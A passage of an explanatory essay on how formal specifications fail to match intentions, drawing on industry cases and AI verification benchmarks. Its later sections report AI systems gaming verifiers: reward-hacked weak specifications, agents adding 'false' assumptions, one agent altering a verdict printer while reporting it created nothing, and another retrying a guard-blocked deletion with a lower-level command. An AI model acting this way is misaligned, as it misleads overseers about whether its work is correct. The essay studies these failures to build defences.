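Another of the seven concerned the length of a string, which can be counted in bytes, code points or visible characters. The model and the code counted different things. The verified versions of leftpad differed on the same choice. The team noticed the mismatch before release, decided the feature would confuse users more than help them, and removed it. A proof about either program alone would probably have preserved whichever meaning of length its author had in mind.

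### Specifications and code that drift apart

A comparison like Cedar's also shows when someone changes the code but not the specification. Without one, the two can diverge unnoticed. The newsletter post *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* explains why teams often accept this. Generating code from a specification, or proving that code matches it, requires a much more detailed specification, which loses the abstraction that made it useful.

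*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes a failed attempt at the database company MongoDB to check an existing system against a formal specification. The team started from a 345-line TLA+ specification of how the database's servers learn which changes a majority of them have copied. They wanted to record what real servers did during tests and check that the specification allowed each recorded sequence.

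The specification left out details that the comparison needed. It assumed that all servers receive news of a new election at once and that there is never more than one leader. Real servers receive the news at different times, and two can briefly act as leader. Davis and colleagues added or changed 252 of the specification's 345 lines. The number of states to check rose from 42,034 to 371,368, and the time to check them rose from two seconds to 14 minutes. Recording a server's state was even harder, because it required holding several locks without disturbing the server's other work.

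The team gave up after ten weeks, having checked only five handwritten tests and one randomised test. Only one of the handwritten tests produced a sequence that the specification allowed. They had hoped that later specifications would take little work to check once the first was working, but concluded that each would take nearly as much work as the first.

The same paper reports a success with a different product, which merges changes that people make to shared data while offline. MongoDB was rewriting the product's server in Go, and the new version had to merge changes exactly as the old C++ version did. One engineer spent a month transcribing the rules for merging lists from C++ into TLA+ and generating tests from the specification. The 4,913 generated tests exercised all 86 branches of the merging code, compared with 18 for the handwritten tests and 79 for random testing. Davis and colleagues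 attribute the success to the small size of the code, about 1,000 lines, and to a specification that followed it closely.

Because the specification follows the code so closely, it can also reproduce the code's errors. The model checker found a pair of operations whose merge never finished, a fault the engineer had faithfully copied from the C++ code. An endless loop is easy to recognise as an error, but a merge that reliably gave an unwelcome result would have been copied into the specification and then into the tests. Checking that all copies of the list end up the same would not have revealed it, because, as they point out, that property would hold even if every merge emptied the list.

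At Category Labs, drift led to a crash. After the proof about Monad's reserve, programmers wrote the code that enforces the reserve. Colleagues had changed how the software treats a balance it reads while running transactions in parallel, but had not explained the change well enough. The new code relied on the old behaviour, and one computer on Monad's test network crashed because a transaction couldn't pay its fee. Category Labs has since proved that the C++ function matches the model, but has not proved the corresponding check in another part of the system, written in Rust. Its older proof about running transactions in parallel doesn't cover changes to the code since February 2025.

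Bornholt and colleagues had also begun with specialised modelling languages. They switched to Rust when they and ShardStore's engineers discussed who would maintain the models. The engineers now use the models in place of real components in their ordinary tests, so an outdated model soon breaks tests they need. People without training in formal methods had last edited 18% of the lines in the checking code. According to slides for *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, a third of the engineers had written models or checks.

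Other teams compare the specification with the code after the code is written. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a 2025 review by Brooker and Desai, describes a tool that Amazon built in 2023 to check the logs of running systems against their specifications. MongoDB had attempted something similar. In *Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB*, Schultz and Demirbas (2025) generate tests from a model of the MongoDB database's storage layer and run them on the real storage layer.

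### What the teams could not specify

Newcombe and colleagues identified a kind of failure they didn't know how to model. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 80. It pauses for two seconds, and 160 requests pile up. Clients that have waited too long send their requests again, so the server receives up to 160 a second. It falls further behind, which causes more repeats. No step violates the design, and the server is still making progress, but customers can't use it.

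TLA+ can express a limit on response time, but no realistic design could meet one because Amazon's disks and networks don't guarantee it. The engineers also didn't regard a very short delay as an error. They knew what they wanted but could not write it as a usable clause. Brooker and Desai call such breakdowns in response time metastable failures and count them among the most important causes of cloud outages. Amazon now studies them with simulations, some of which reuse its formal models, but Brooker and Desai describe the tools as still at an early stage.

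The storage team also left availability and performance to other methods. It didn't check what happens when a disk fills up. It had found no effective way to automate checks for crashes during overlapping operations, so it left those out too.

Some omissions came from trusting a colleague's assurance. The TLA⁺ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* includes an account from Intel, where only one bug in the detailed chip designs covered by early verification reached finished silicon. The bug was missed because the engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that the circuit would never interact with certain protocols. This was a false assumption about the circuit's environment, although the environment in this case was another part of the same chip.

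Category Labs wishes it had proved two more properties, which would have ruled out two problems in Monad. Monad cancelled some transactions unnecessarily, and a program could make a caller's whole transaction fail by overspending from its own account. Both problems harmed users without violating the theorem about fees. It identified the properties "in hindsight", so by the criterion applied earlier to leftpad and WPA2, they look more like new requirements than defects in the original specification.

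Sometimes there is no settled intention to write down. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, the document format. Programs that open PDFs try to repair malformed files, each in its own way, because users blame the program when a file won't open. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Galois concedes that its finished specification describes neither what existing programs do nor what they should do. Nobody could say which behaviours belonged to the set I from the sorting example.

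### Successes are easier to publish

Most of these accounts come from people who introduced the methods they describe and wrote about their own employer's products. Newcombe and colleagues report that TLA+ added significant value on all ten systems. Teams that learned nothing from writing a specification would have little reason to publish, so the published accounts may overrepresent successes.

Brooker and Desai later reported that as TLA+ spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive with it. The early figure of two to three weeks for learning it probably reflects who volunteered. Amazon now also uses a language called P, in which a design looks more like the programs its engineers already write. One entry in the table of Amazon's bugs seems to be less of a discovery than it appears, because according to the text, the team already knew about the bug from months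 of testing. TLA+ reproduced it in seconds and then showed that the team's reviewed fix didn't work.

Galois's *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* gives an idea of what goes unpublished. It reports that most of the company's conversations with potential clients end without a project, usually because the client would gain too little for the cost. Galois sells this work, so it has no reason to exaggerate how often clients decline.

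It also describes how caveats get lost as results are passed on. Its proofs about an Amazon cryptography library came with 30 or 40 caveats. In a typical project, the client's engineers simplify the caveats, the chief technology officer hears only the results, and the publicity department announces that the system has no bugs. Brooker and Desai's review contains a milder case. It says the Cedar team proved security properties of "the implementation", but later explains that the proofs were about the model and that Amazon tests the production code against it.

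The companies' admissions of problems, such as MongoDB's abandoned project and the errors in Amazon's own models, are therefore the most reliable part of this record. Many of the reported bugs are also specific enough to be credible, and anyone can inspect Cedar's code and proofs. The claim that no other method would have found Amazon's bugs is weaker. It has some support in the case of DynamoDB, where reviews and extensive tests had missed the bug, but none of these companies compared a team that wrote specifications with a similar team that didn't.

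## How errors in specifications are found and how many remain

Until recently, according to Goldweber and colleagues, the only way to find an error in a specification was to read it carefully. Several other methods now exist, most of which borrow from software testing. Each compares the specification with another account of what people want, such as an English description, a set of examples or a working program. Which errors a method can find depends on what it compares the specification with.

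### Running a specification on examples

Software can often turn a specification written in logic into a program that checks whether a given input and output satisfy it. People can then run the program on cases where they already know the right answer. *Verus-SpecGym*, the May 2026 test of how well language models write specifications, uses four groups of cases. One of its examples is finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, with positions counted from 0.

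| Case | What the specification should do | Faulty specification that the case exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept the input | One that requires a strictly increasing array |
| The array 3, 2, 3 | Reject the input | One that checks only the array's length |
| Searching the first array for 24, with the answer −1 for "absent" | Accept the output | One that allows only positions inside the array |
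| Searching the first array for 20, with the answer 3 | Reject the output | One that allows any position where 20 occurs |

The specifications in the first and last rows would let a faulty program pass verification, because one requires nothing for arrays with repeated values and the other permits a wrong answer. The middle two are too strict. One requires the program to handle unsorted arrays, and the other forbids the only correct answer when the number is not in the array.

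The benchmark's 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors try to break each other's programs with inputs called hacks. If the site rejects a hack as invalid, the specification should reject that input too. If the site accepts the hack and the rival's program gives a wrong answer, the specification should reject that answer. A task has 234 cases on average, and a specification has to handle all of them correctly.

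Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models tested, wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8%. If the test had included only cases that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, so many of its specifications failed only because they accepted cases they should have rejected. Difficulty with the tasks themselves explains few of its failures. When the researchers had it write ordinary Python programs for 187 tasks where its specification was wrong, it solved 153 of them.

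When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the cases had shown to be wrong. Asking a language model whether a specification is right would take less work than collecting hacks, but it can miss errors.

Checking a specification against examples reveals an error only if one of the examples exposes it. Someone who tried the verified versions of leftpad only on plain English words would not have noticed that one counts bytes and another counts code points. The method also needs known answers, which are available for contest problems but not for most software.

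### What a reader finds and what a proof finds

A reader who compares a specification with a task description can notice a missing clause or a misreading without a test case for it. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually exact figures on what such reading adds to automatic checks.

Researchers had language models write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming exercises. Each specification contains two versions of the postcondition. The first defines a correct answer and may refer to infinitely many candidates, while the second can be run on test cases. An equivalence theorem states that the two versions accept the same outputs for every valid input.

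All the specifications had passed their test cases and review by AI judges before AI agents tried to prove these theorems. The attempts exposed errors in 31 of the exercises, and in 19 of them the error was in the version that the tests never run. After Wang and colleagues repaired the 31 exercises, they had proofs of all 3,037 theorems.

One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, also read the 300 exercises in the test set without consulting any model. This review and the proof attempts together found 14 specification errors. Of these, the review alone found nine, the proof attempts alone found two, and both found three.

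In the nine cases that only the reader caught, the agents had proved the equivalence theorem even though the postcondition was wrong. Suppose an exercise asks for the second-largest *different* number in a list, and both versions count repeats. For the list 9, 9, 4, both accept 9, though the right answer is 4. The two versions agree on every input, so the theorem is true, and the tests also pass if no test list repeats its largest number. Proving the theorem shows that the two formulas are equivalent, but not that either one matches the exercise.

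One of the two errors that the reader missed was in a clause of the form

∀i, i < n → A ↔ B

which looks as if it means that for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does. Lean groups the symbols differently, as (i < n → A) ↔ B. When i is n or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so B has to be true there as well. As a result, the specification rejected every possible output. A person who knows what the clause is meant to express will easily read it that way, but a proof assistant can't. The other error was a comparison of distances in floating-point arithmetic, which Lean treats as a black box, so nobody could have proved the theorem.

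Wang and colleagues then trained two models to write specifications, and examined some that the tests and AI judges had accepted. The equivalence theorem held for 497 of 501. Two reviewers read 100 of them and found errors in ten. All ten had preconditions that allowed inputs the exercise excludes, for example by omitting a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. Such an error can make a correct program impossible to verify, but it doesn't allow a faulty program to pass verification.

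### Breaking the program on purpose

PK's negative tests are a form of mutation testing. They break a verified program on purpose and check whether it still verifies. *MutDafny* (2025) applies the same idea to Dafny programs.

In *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, Bugrara (2019) tried the method on SimpleMultiSig, an Ethereum program that holds money for several owners. The program sends a payment or other instruction to another account only if enough owners, three in Bugrara's version, have signed it. The specification has seven rules. One requires the program to refuse a request unless three different owners have signed it. Another requires a successful request to call the other account exactly once, with the contents that the owners signed. The prover confirmed all seven, taking between 2 and 49 minutes for each.

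Bugrara then wrote 32 faulty variants of the program and ran the prover on them to check that it could no longer confirm the whole specification. The paper describes three of the variants in detail.

| Fault in the variant | Rules proved | Rules that failed | Rules that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It calls the other account twice | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| It puts 0 in place of a code that identifies the type of message being signed | 1 | 0 | 6 |
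| It doesn't check that the three signatures come from different owners | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The last fault would let one owner sign three times and empty the wallet, so it matters that the specification excludes it. The result for the message code is weaker evidence, because the prover failed to finish within three hours and didn't show that any rule was false of that variant. Bugrara assumed that a rule proved in under an hour for the correct program would never be proved for a variant if three hours weren't enough. But in an earlier experiment, adding an unused parameter to a correct program made the prover exceed a 30-minute limit.

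Bugrara used the variants partly to check the prover, a large program that might wrongly report that a rule holds. They do this, and they also test whether the rules are too weak, but they can reveal a missing clause only if someone thinks of breaking the corresponding part of the program. All seven rules concern the function that carries out requests, not the code that records the owners when the contract is set up. A variant whose setup code added a stranger to the list of owners should therefore still satisfy every rule.

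Mutation also can't find a property that the original program lacks. The archive parser in lean-zip never compared the stated size of the data with the size of the file, so there was no check for a mutation to remove. A variant that survives may be harmless, so *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark for repairing real software with proofs, requires the verifier to reject 80% of variants rather than all.

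### Proving that a specification is false

The seL4 team gained confidence in its specification by proving that it implies integrity. A proof can also reveal an error in a specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs to check a benchmark published in August 2026. The benchmark contains 43 software projects translated into Lean and 2,705 specifications, each stating one property. AI agents translated the projects and drafted the new specifications, and the researchers reviewed every one.

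Two AI agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex, also audited the specifications. An agent could submit a proof that the reference program doesn't satisfy a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that several specifications contradict each other. Lean checked each proof, so the result didn't depend on an agent's opinion. People then compared the specification with the original software to decide what had gone wrong.

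One contradiction concerned Base64, a way of writing data as text. A specification required the decoder to recognise "=" as padding, but another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard numbering of characters, which includes "=". No decoder can do both. The reviewers had read both specifications without noticing the conflict, which Codex proved in one line of arithmetic. The repaired version exempts "=" from rejection.

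The second example involves bitmasks, which are rows of bits. According to the specification, combining two bitmasks with "and" gives a result as long as the first. But the program pairs up the bits and stops when the shorter row runs out, so if the first row has five bits and the second has three, the result has three. The specification lacked the condition that both rows have the same length. Four other specifications in that project failed for rows so long that the number of 1s no longer fits in 64 bits. The first repair Ye and colleagues drafted for those four was also wrong, and the second agent rejected it.

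The audit found 38 faulty specifications in nine of the projects. Eighteen came from a mistake in translation, 16 of them in one data compression project. Another 17 lacked a condition, as in the bitmask example. Two didn't match the reference program, and one involved the Base64 conflict.

This kind of audit finds specifications that require the impossible or something the reference program doesn't do, but it can't find ones that require too little. Every correct sorting program satisfies the specification that allows returning an empty list, and that specification contradicts nothing, so no agent could disprove it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't ensure a specification is complete, and they rely on human review for that.

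### Translating a specification back into English

Someone who can't read Lean or Dafny could still check a specification if a language model explained it. But a model that has just read the requirement "sort a list" may report that the specification describes sorting even when it doesn't. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore use two models. One describes the specification in English without access to the requirement, and the other checks whether the description and the requirement express the same guarantee.

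For example, a program is supposed to remove the front element of an array. The specification instead keeps elements 0 to length − 2, so 4, 5, 6 must become 4, 5 rather than 5, 6. The first model describes the result as all elements except the last, and the second flags that the element is removed from the wrong end.

Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a formal statement. They or earlier researchers made the faulty pairs by altering one side of a correct pair. In about a third of all the pairs, the formal statement had been rewritten without changing its meaning, for instance by adding a double negation, so that a model couldn't score well just by spotting signs of editing. A model's score is the average of the percentage of correct pairs it accepts and the percentage of faulty pairs it rejects.

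| Language | One model sees both texts | The same, with hints | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

The hints, which claimcheck's second model also receives, are a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. Most of claimcheck's advantage over the model with hints comes from raising fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, fewer than the 95.9% caught by the model with hints. Hiding the requirement from the first model seems to help, because the share of faulty statements claimcheck caught was 6 to 9 percentage points lower when that model could see it.

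The advantage also depends on the judge model. Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, using a variant of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the specification. A single call with hints then did about as well. The test is also fairly easy, because every statement is short and most of the faulty ones in Isabelle and Rocq are negations of the correct statement.

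An English description can also hide a difference that the formal text would show. For example, a model's description of leftpad's specification might be that the result must have length n. This would match a requirement for length n even if one length is measured in bytes and the other in visible characters.

### Estimating what is left

Ye and colleagues found and repaired 38 faulty specifications in Vero before its release, or 1.4% of the benchmark's 2,705 specifications. This percentage covers only the faults their audit caught, so it isn't an error rate for the published benchmark. It also excludes projects that they audited and then dropped for not reaching the quality they wanted.

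The overlap between the two agents gives a rough estimate of how many cases they missed. Claude found 33 of the cases and Codex found 30, with 25 in common, so Claude caught five in six of Codex's. If Claude caught the same share of all the cases this kind of audit can find, the total is about 40. The two agents found 38 between them, which leaves one or two. This estimate is probably too low, since an error that is hard for one agent to find is likely to be hard for the other. It also doesn't cover specifications that are too weak.

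The same reasoning applies to the 300 exercises that the AuXSpec researcher read. Proof attempts found five errors in them, three of which the researcher had caught by reading. If the researcher also caught three in five of the errors that proofs can't reveal, the 12 errors found by reading came from a total of 20. Reading and proof attempts together found 14, which leaves about six undiscovered. The estimate rests on only five errors, so the true number could easily be several times larger or smaller.

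Wang and colleagues corrected the errors they found in 300 exercises, but nobody has reviewed the other 2,737. Nine of the 300 had an error that the tests, the AI judges and the equivalence proof had all missed. At the same rate, about 80 of the unreviewed exercises would have a wrong specification despite a valid equivalence proof.

Checks of published specifications have found more errors. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that around 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks allow results they should rule out. Amster and colleagues recount that Bursuc and colleagues read specifications from their own benchmark and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated. These figures come from short exercises, where a reader can hold the whole task in mind,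 so they can't be applied directly to a system like seL4, whose specification is far longer but has also had far more scrutiny.

### Every check needs another statement of the intention

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) explains why no algorithm can settle whether a specification matches an intention. The specification is formal but the intention is not, so an algorithm can't compare them until someone writes the intention down, and what they write can also be wrong. *Testing Specifications In Dafny*, an abstract about IronSpec, also raises the question of who checks the specification.

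Each method above checks a specification against something that may itself be wrong. AuXSpec's test cases took their expected answers from reference solutions to the exercises, so a mistake in a solution would carry over to the tests. Mutation testing uses the unaltered program as its standard. Claimcheck relies on the English requirement, but in 62 of its Dafny pairs, the requirement is what someone had altered. The comparison can show that the two sides of a pair differ, but not which one people wanted. Checking the examples or the requirement would take another statement of what people intended, which would also need checking.

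Comparing two fallible statements is still useful, because an error goes undetected only if both contain it. Suppose a specification and a set of examples each have a 5% chance of being wrong about some point. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and the comparison still exposes the problem unless they are wrong in the same way. If one was derived from the other, the chance that both are wrong can be as high as 5%. The nine errors that AuXSpec's equivalence proofs missed fit this pattern, since the models wrote the runnable postcondition to match the one they already had.

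Different kinds of statements tend to fail in different places. Many people who would forget to specify that a sorting function's output must be a permutation of its input can see at once that an empty list is the wrong output for 3, 1, 2. Judging one example takes much less foresight than stating a rule that covers every case, so a chain of checks can reasonably stop at examples that people find obvious.

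Comparing a specification with independently written sources doesn't reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of. Before anyone had described timing attacks, different people could have written a cryptographer's specification, the published standard and its test vectors, and all three could still have left out timing.

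## What happens when an AI system searches for ways to satisfy a specification

Fonseca and colleagues argue from redundancy that a mistake in proved code survives only if the specification fails to rule it out or the verifier fails to detect it. Their argument treats the programmer's mistake and the gap in the specification as separate accidents that happen to fall in the same place.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a component has a 10% chance of containing a coding error and its specification has a 2% chance of a gap that would hide the error. If the two are independent, 0.2% of components, or 1 in 500, are wrong despite their proof. Now suppose an AI system writes the component and gains something from the gap, such as an easier proof or a higher reward. It uses the gap wherever there is one, whether or not it would otherwise have made a coding error, so the failure rate approaches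 2%, or 1 in 50.

The 2% figure holds only if the system finds every gap and prefers exploiting it over writing a correct program. A system that found only half of the gaps would fail 1% of the time. The figure is too low in another respect, because a programmer's error has to match one particular gap, while a searching system can use any of them. If a specification has ten places where a gap could occur, each with an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one gap is about 18%.

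Search would also make known kinds of specification error more dangerous. The faulty specifications in Amazon's C library, IronFleet and the AWS encryption library apparently did not result in incorrect programs, because the programmers understood the task and wrote code that did more than the specifications required. A system that aims only to pass verification has no incentive to write code that does more.

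Optimism about AI-written proofs is usually about the proof, not the specification. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, calls the pairing of language models with proof checkers "a marriage made in heaven" because an independent checker can test the model's output, so nobody has to trust the model. This is true of the proof if the checker is sound, but the checker does not test whether the specification is correct.

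### Training a model on the verifier's verdict

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained language models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. They trained the models first on 3,000 examples, then by reinforcement learning on 4,500 more programs. In one version of the training, a model received reward if its specification compiled and Dafny could prove that the program met it, regardless of how much the specification required.

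A second version added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. If the reference has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the model's specification has P′ and Q′, Dafny has to prove

P ⇒ P′ and P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q)

or in words, that the model's specification allows every input the reference allows, and that on those inputs it permits no result the reference forbids. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models, with 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, on 512 programs they had not seen. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

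| Model and training | Accepted by Dafny | At least as strong as the reference | Accepted but not as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, before reinforcement learning | 33.6% | 18.0% | 15.6% |
| Smallest, rewarded for acceptance | 92.8% | 20.7% | 72.1% |
| Smallest, rewarded for strength as well | 65.8% | 30.1% | 35.7% |
| Largest, before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% | 28.7% |
| Largest, rewarded for acceptance | 92.6% | 37.3% | 55.3% |
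| Largest, rewarded for strength as well | 85.9% | 55.3% | 30.6% |

Rewarding models only for passing the verifier nearly tripled the smallest model's pass rate, but almost all of the gain came from weak specifications. Some constrained nothing, such as one model's specification of a game board's constructor, which had clauses like 500 ≤ 5000 and "abc" = "abc".

In a less obvious example, a program looks for a cell marked "p" in a square grid and returns its position. The reference specification requires the returned cell to lie in the grid and contain a "p", provided the grid has one. The specification from the model trained on acceptance requires only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the width of the grid. A program that always returned the top left corner would satisfy it.

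The model trained on strength did better. If both coordinates are −1, its specification requires the grid to have no "p", and if neither is −1, it requires the cell at those coordinates to contain a "p". Yan and colleagues present this as strictly stronger than the reference because it also covers grids without a "p", but the printed version should fail the second check. It requires nothing when exactly one coordinate is −1, so a program may return (−1, 0) for every grid, which the reference forbids whenever the grid has a "p".

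The models may have written weak specifications because they were exploiting the reward or because they couldn't write better ones. Yan and colleagues write in one place that the model exploits the reward, and in another that reward hacking is the likely explanation. The comparison between rewards supports this explanation. The models started from the same point and practised on the same programs, so lack of ability can't explain why the share of weak specifications depended so much on the reward.

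The training probably reinforced ordinary errors, though. Before reinforcement learning, most of the models' attempts already described only part of what a program does, and the reward then favoured attempts that left out whatever Dafny could not prove. The result is specification gaming whatever the cause, although a careful engineer might also drop a clause that Dafny cannot prove.

The stronger reward needs a reference specification to compare with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, and people only spot-checked the results, so a specification that is at least as strong as its reference can still be weak.

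### Agents that write their own specifications

The agents in *SWE-Proof* were told to write proofs but were not trained on the verifier's verdict. The benchmark covers 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, an automated pipeline prepared a specification that the maintainers' fix satisfies and the original code violates, then froze the specification.

AI reviewers attacked the frozen specifications by writing programs that a reader of the bug report would call wrong and checking whether the verifier accepted them. They broke 2 of about 3,000 specifications, a count that includes a second set of tasks and several specification languages. However, the pipeline had already revised every specification that earlier attacks had broken, so a result near zero was almost guaranteed.

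Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote its own specifications for the same 500 tasks, using only the bug report and the project's code. Three AI reviewers judged each specification and could test it by running the verifier on wrong programs. The columns show the three verification tools, and a specification can have more than one fault.

| Reviewers' finding | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every check | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
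| Accepts a wrong version of a function it describes | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Rejects correct behaviour | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Leaves out part of what the repair must do | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

The attack on the frozen specifications is closest to the second row, which has a failure rate of 3 to 6%. Omissions were far more common. For example, a specification might describe one function precisely but not mention another that the repair also has to change.

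The pipeline had access to the maintainers' repair and the hidden tests, which the agent did not have, and its specifications had been through repeated attacks and corrections. Freezing the specifications does not explain the difference, because it only preserves what somebody has written.

One of the tasks concerns a web form with separate fields for year, month and day. A visitor could crash the server by entering an enormous year. The code already handled ordinary invalid dates by returning the three numbers joined by hyphens, and the agent did the same for enormous years. The agent's specification distinguished two outcomes, a valid date and a fallback, and the proof succeeded at the first attempt. But the maintainers' repair returns "0-0-0" for an enormous year so that the form will reject it, whereas the agent's repair returned "1234567821345678-1-1". The specification did not describe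 the returned text, so both repairs satisfied it.

The agent had run its repair, seen that string and correctly concluded that the crash was gone. In the passages that *SWE-Proof* quotes, the bug report describes only the crash and doesn't mention "0-0-0". The reviewers, however, could see the maintainers' repair and the names of the hidden tests. By the criterion applied earlier to leftpad and WPA2, some of the omissions they counted may be new demands, so the rates in the last row are probably too high as a measure of the agent's mistakes.

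Another result does not depend on the reviewers. In one run of all 500 tasks, the agent had to write a specification, a program proved to satisfy it, and the actual repair. The verifier accepted 498 of the programs, but 69 of the accompanying repairs, or 14%, failed the project's hidden tests. About 15% of repairs failed when the agent wrote no specification, so the proofs filtered out almost none of the faulty repairs.

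Redundancy can therefore disappear without any exploitation. In the invented illustration, the failure rate is close to 10% if the same agent writes the program and the specification and every misunderstanding enters both. The order in which the agent worked makes such shared misunderstandings likely. In about three quarters of its attempts, it edited the project's code before it had a verified program, so it could carry a misreading from the repair into the specification.

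Correct specifications helped on the first set of tasks but not on the second. On the first set, averaged over four runs with Nagini, the agent repaired 85% of the bugs unaided, 92% when it knew which functions to change, and 96% when it also had the frozen specification. On the second set, where the repairs were about ten times as long, it repaired 56 to 60% of the bugs with the specification and 61% without it. *SWE-Proof* suggests that a specification of the central behaviour may have drawn the agent's attention away from the rest of the repair.

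The agent also showed little sign of trying to weaken the specifications it received, which would have made its proofs easier. The specifications contained 7,079 clauses in total, and no run lost more than 15. Only one of 2,000 submissions changed a clause and still succeeded. However, reviewers checked for such changes, so weakening a specification would have been a poor strategy.

### Specifications that agents cannot edit

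Other agents have taken shortcuts. In his earlier SPARK project, Philipp saw an agent add an assumption to make failing proof conditions pass and then report success. He also cites AlphaVerus, a system that produces verified Rust programs, whose model learned to add the assumption "false". Anything follows from "false", so the verifier accepts whatever comes next.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) therefore treats every agent as if it might cheat. It describes a "verification farm" in which agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of verified Rust. A person reviewed the specifications, about 2,500 lines in Isabelle and about as many in a version for the Rust verifier Verus, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. After review the specifications are frozen, and software blocks the implementing agents from changing them.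 An agent that finds a specification unworkable can report the problem but not correct it.

The farm produces checkers for the answers of automatic solvers. If a solver reports that a formula can be true, it can give values that make the formula true, and anyone can test them. If it reports that no such values exist, it has no values to show, but it can write out a certificate, a series of small steps leading to a contradiction, and a checker tests each step. For most kinds of certificate the farm has two checkers, one generated from Isabelle and one written in Rust, so a false certificate would have to pass both.

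Philipp tested the farm by planting defects in it. He first asked agents to attack it on their own initiative, but their safety training mostly made them refuse or stop. One of them had already altered the function that prints a checker's verdict, although it reported creating nothing. Philipp then switched to a fixed list of defects.

The verified checkers rejected every false proof on the list, but the test exposed six gaps in the tools around them, which guard the specifications and look for hidden assumptions. For example, the guard blocked changes to a frozen specification through the agents' editing tools but missed the same changes made another way. After repairs, the farm stopped every planted defect, but Philipp points out that this doesn't show it would stop the next variant. The guards also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might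 succeed.

He concedes that his data do not separate honest error from gaming. One incident suggests that the two may differ little in practice. While cleaning up after the test, an agent tried to delete leftover material, and a guard blocked it. The agent's purpose was legitimate, but it then tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover. A different safeguard stopped it.

Freezing a specification also preserves its errors. The frozen specification for one of the checkers requires only that the formula has no solution whenever the checker accepts a certificate. A checker that rejects everything satisfies this, and so does one with a secret trigger that makes it reject valid certificates. The farm's tests and examples would catch the first, but Philipp argues that only a review of the specification can deal with the second.

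Reviews found serious problems that the agents' own checks missed. One specification, which describes the language Verus uses just before it queries the solver Z3, failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' validation tool had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer got the farm to certify a false result because two trusted programs interpreted the same symbol differently.

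Philipp calls the reviews independent because the reviewing agents could not see the other agents' output. But all the agents came from one family of models, and he acknowledges that their errors may not be independent. The *SWE-Proof* results give a reason to take this possibility seriously. Philipp suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair.

### Faults in proof checkers and solvers

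A fault in a verifier gives a searching system another gap to exploit. Philipp found faults in three proof checkers and five solvers by comparing tools' results with those of the farm's checkers and with other independent results.

One of the proof checkers, drat-trim, can misread numbers that start with zero. Philipp gave it a formula requiring the eighth variable to be true and the tenth to be false, which is easy to satisfy. The tenth variable appeared in the formula as "010", which drat-trim read as a base-8 number, equal to eight. It therefore processed the formula as if the eighth variable had to be both true and false, and accepted a proof that the formula has no solution.

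Philipp asked Z3 for a set that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and whose union with itself has four elements. Z3 reported that no such set exists, but {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions.

A wrong answer of this kind from Z3 could let Verus or Dafny accept a false claim. But Verus never sends Z3 queries about sets in this form, and none of the faults affected the farm's results. The farm also obtained certificates for all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to Z3 about 20 packages of code, so there is no need to trust Z3 for those queries. These packages were the farm's own checkers and small examples, so Philipp doesn't claim the same coverage for other code.

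The certificates do not cover the part of Verus that translates Rust code into the intermediate language. Philipp knows of three faults in that part. Each lets Verus accept a function with a false postcondition, because Verus sends Z3 the wrong query. Z3 solves that query correctly, so the certificate is valid.

Deliberate testing revealed these faults, and the maintainers of several tools fixed theirs within days of Philipp's reports in November 2026. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that, after the July fault in Lean's proof checker, de Moura warned that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Brossard credits the exploit of the July fault to a person.

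### Valid proofs of the wrong problem

A proof can also be correct but address the wrong problem. Philipp found an example in Sundance, a new solver for program verification. Its input can withdraw conditions stated earlier. Philipp's test stated that x is 1, withdrew this, stated that x is 2, and asked whether the remaining conditions could hold, which they can. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered no, and produced a proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. One of the farm's verified checkers correctly accepted this proof, because it is valid for the problem that Sundance had written down.

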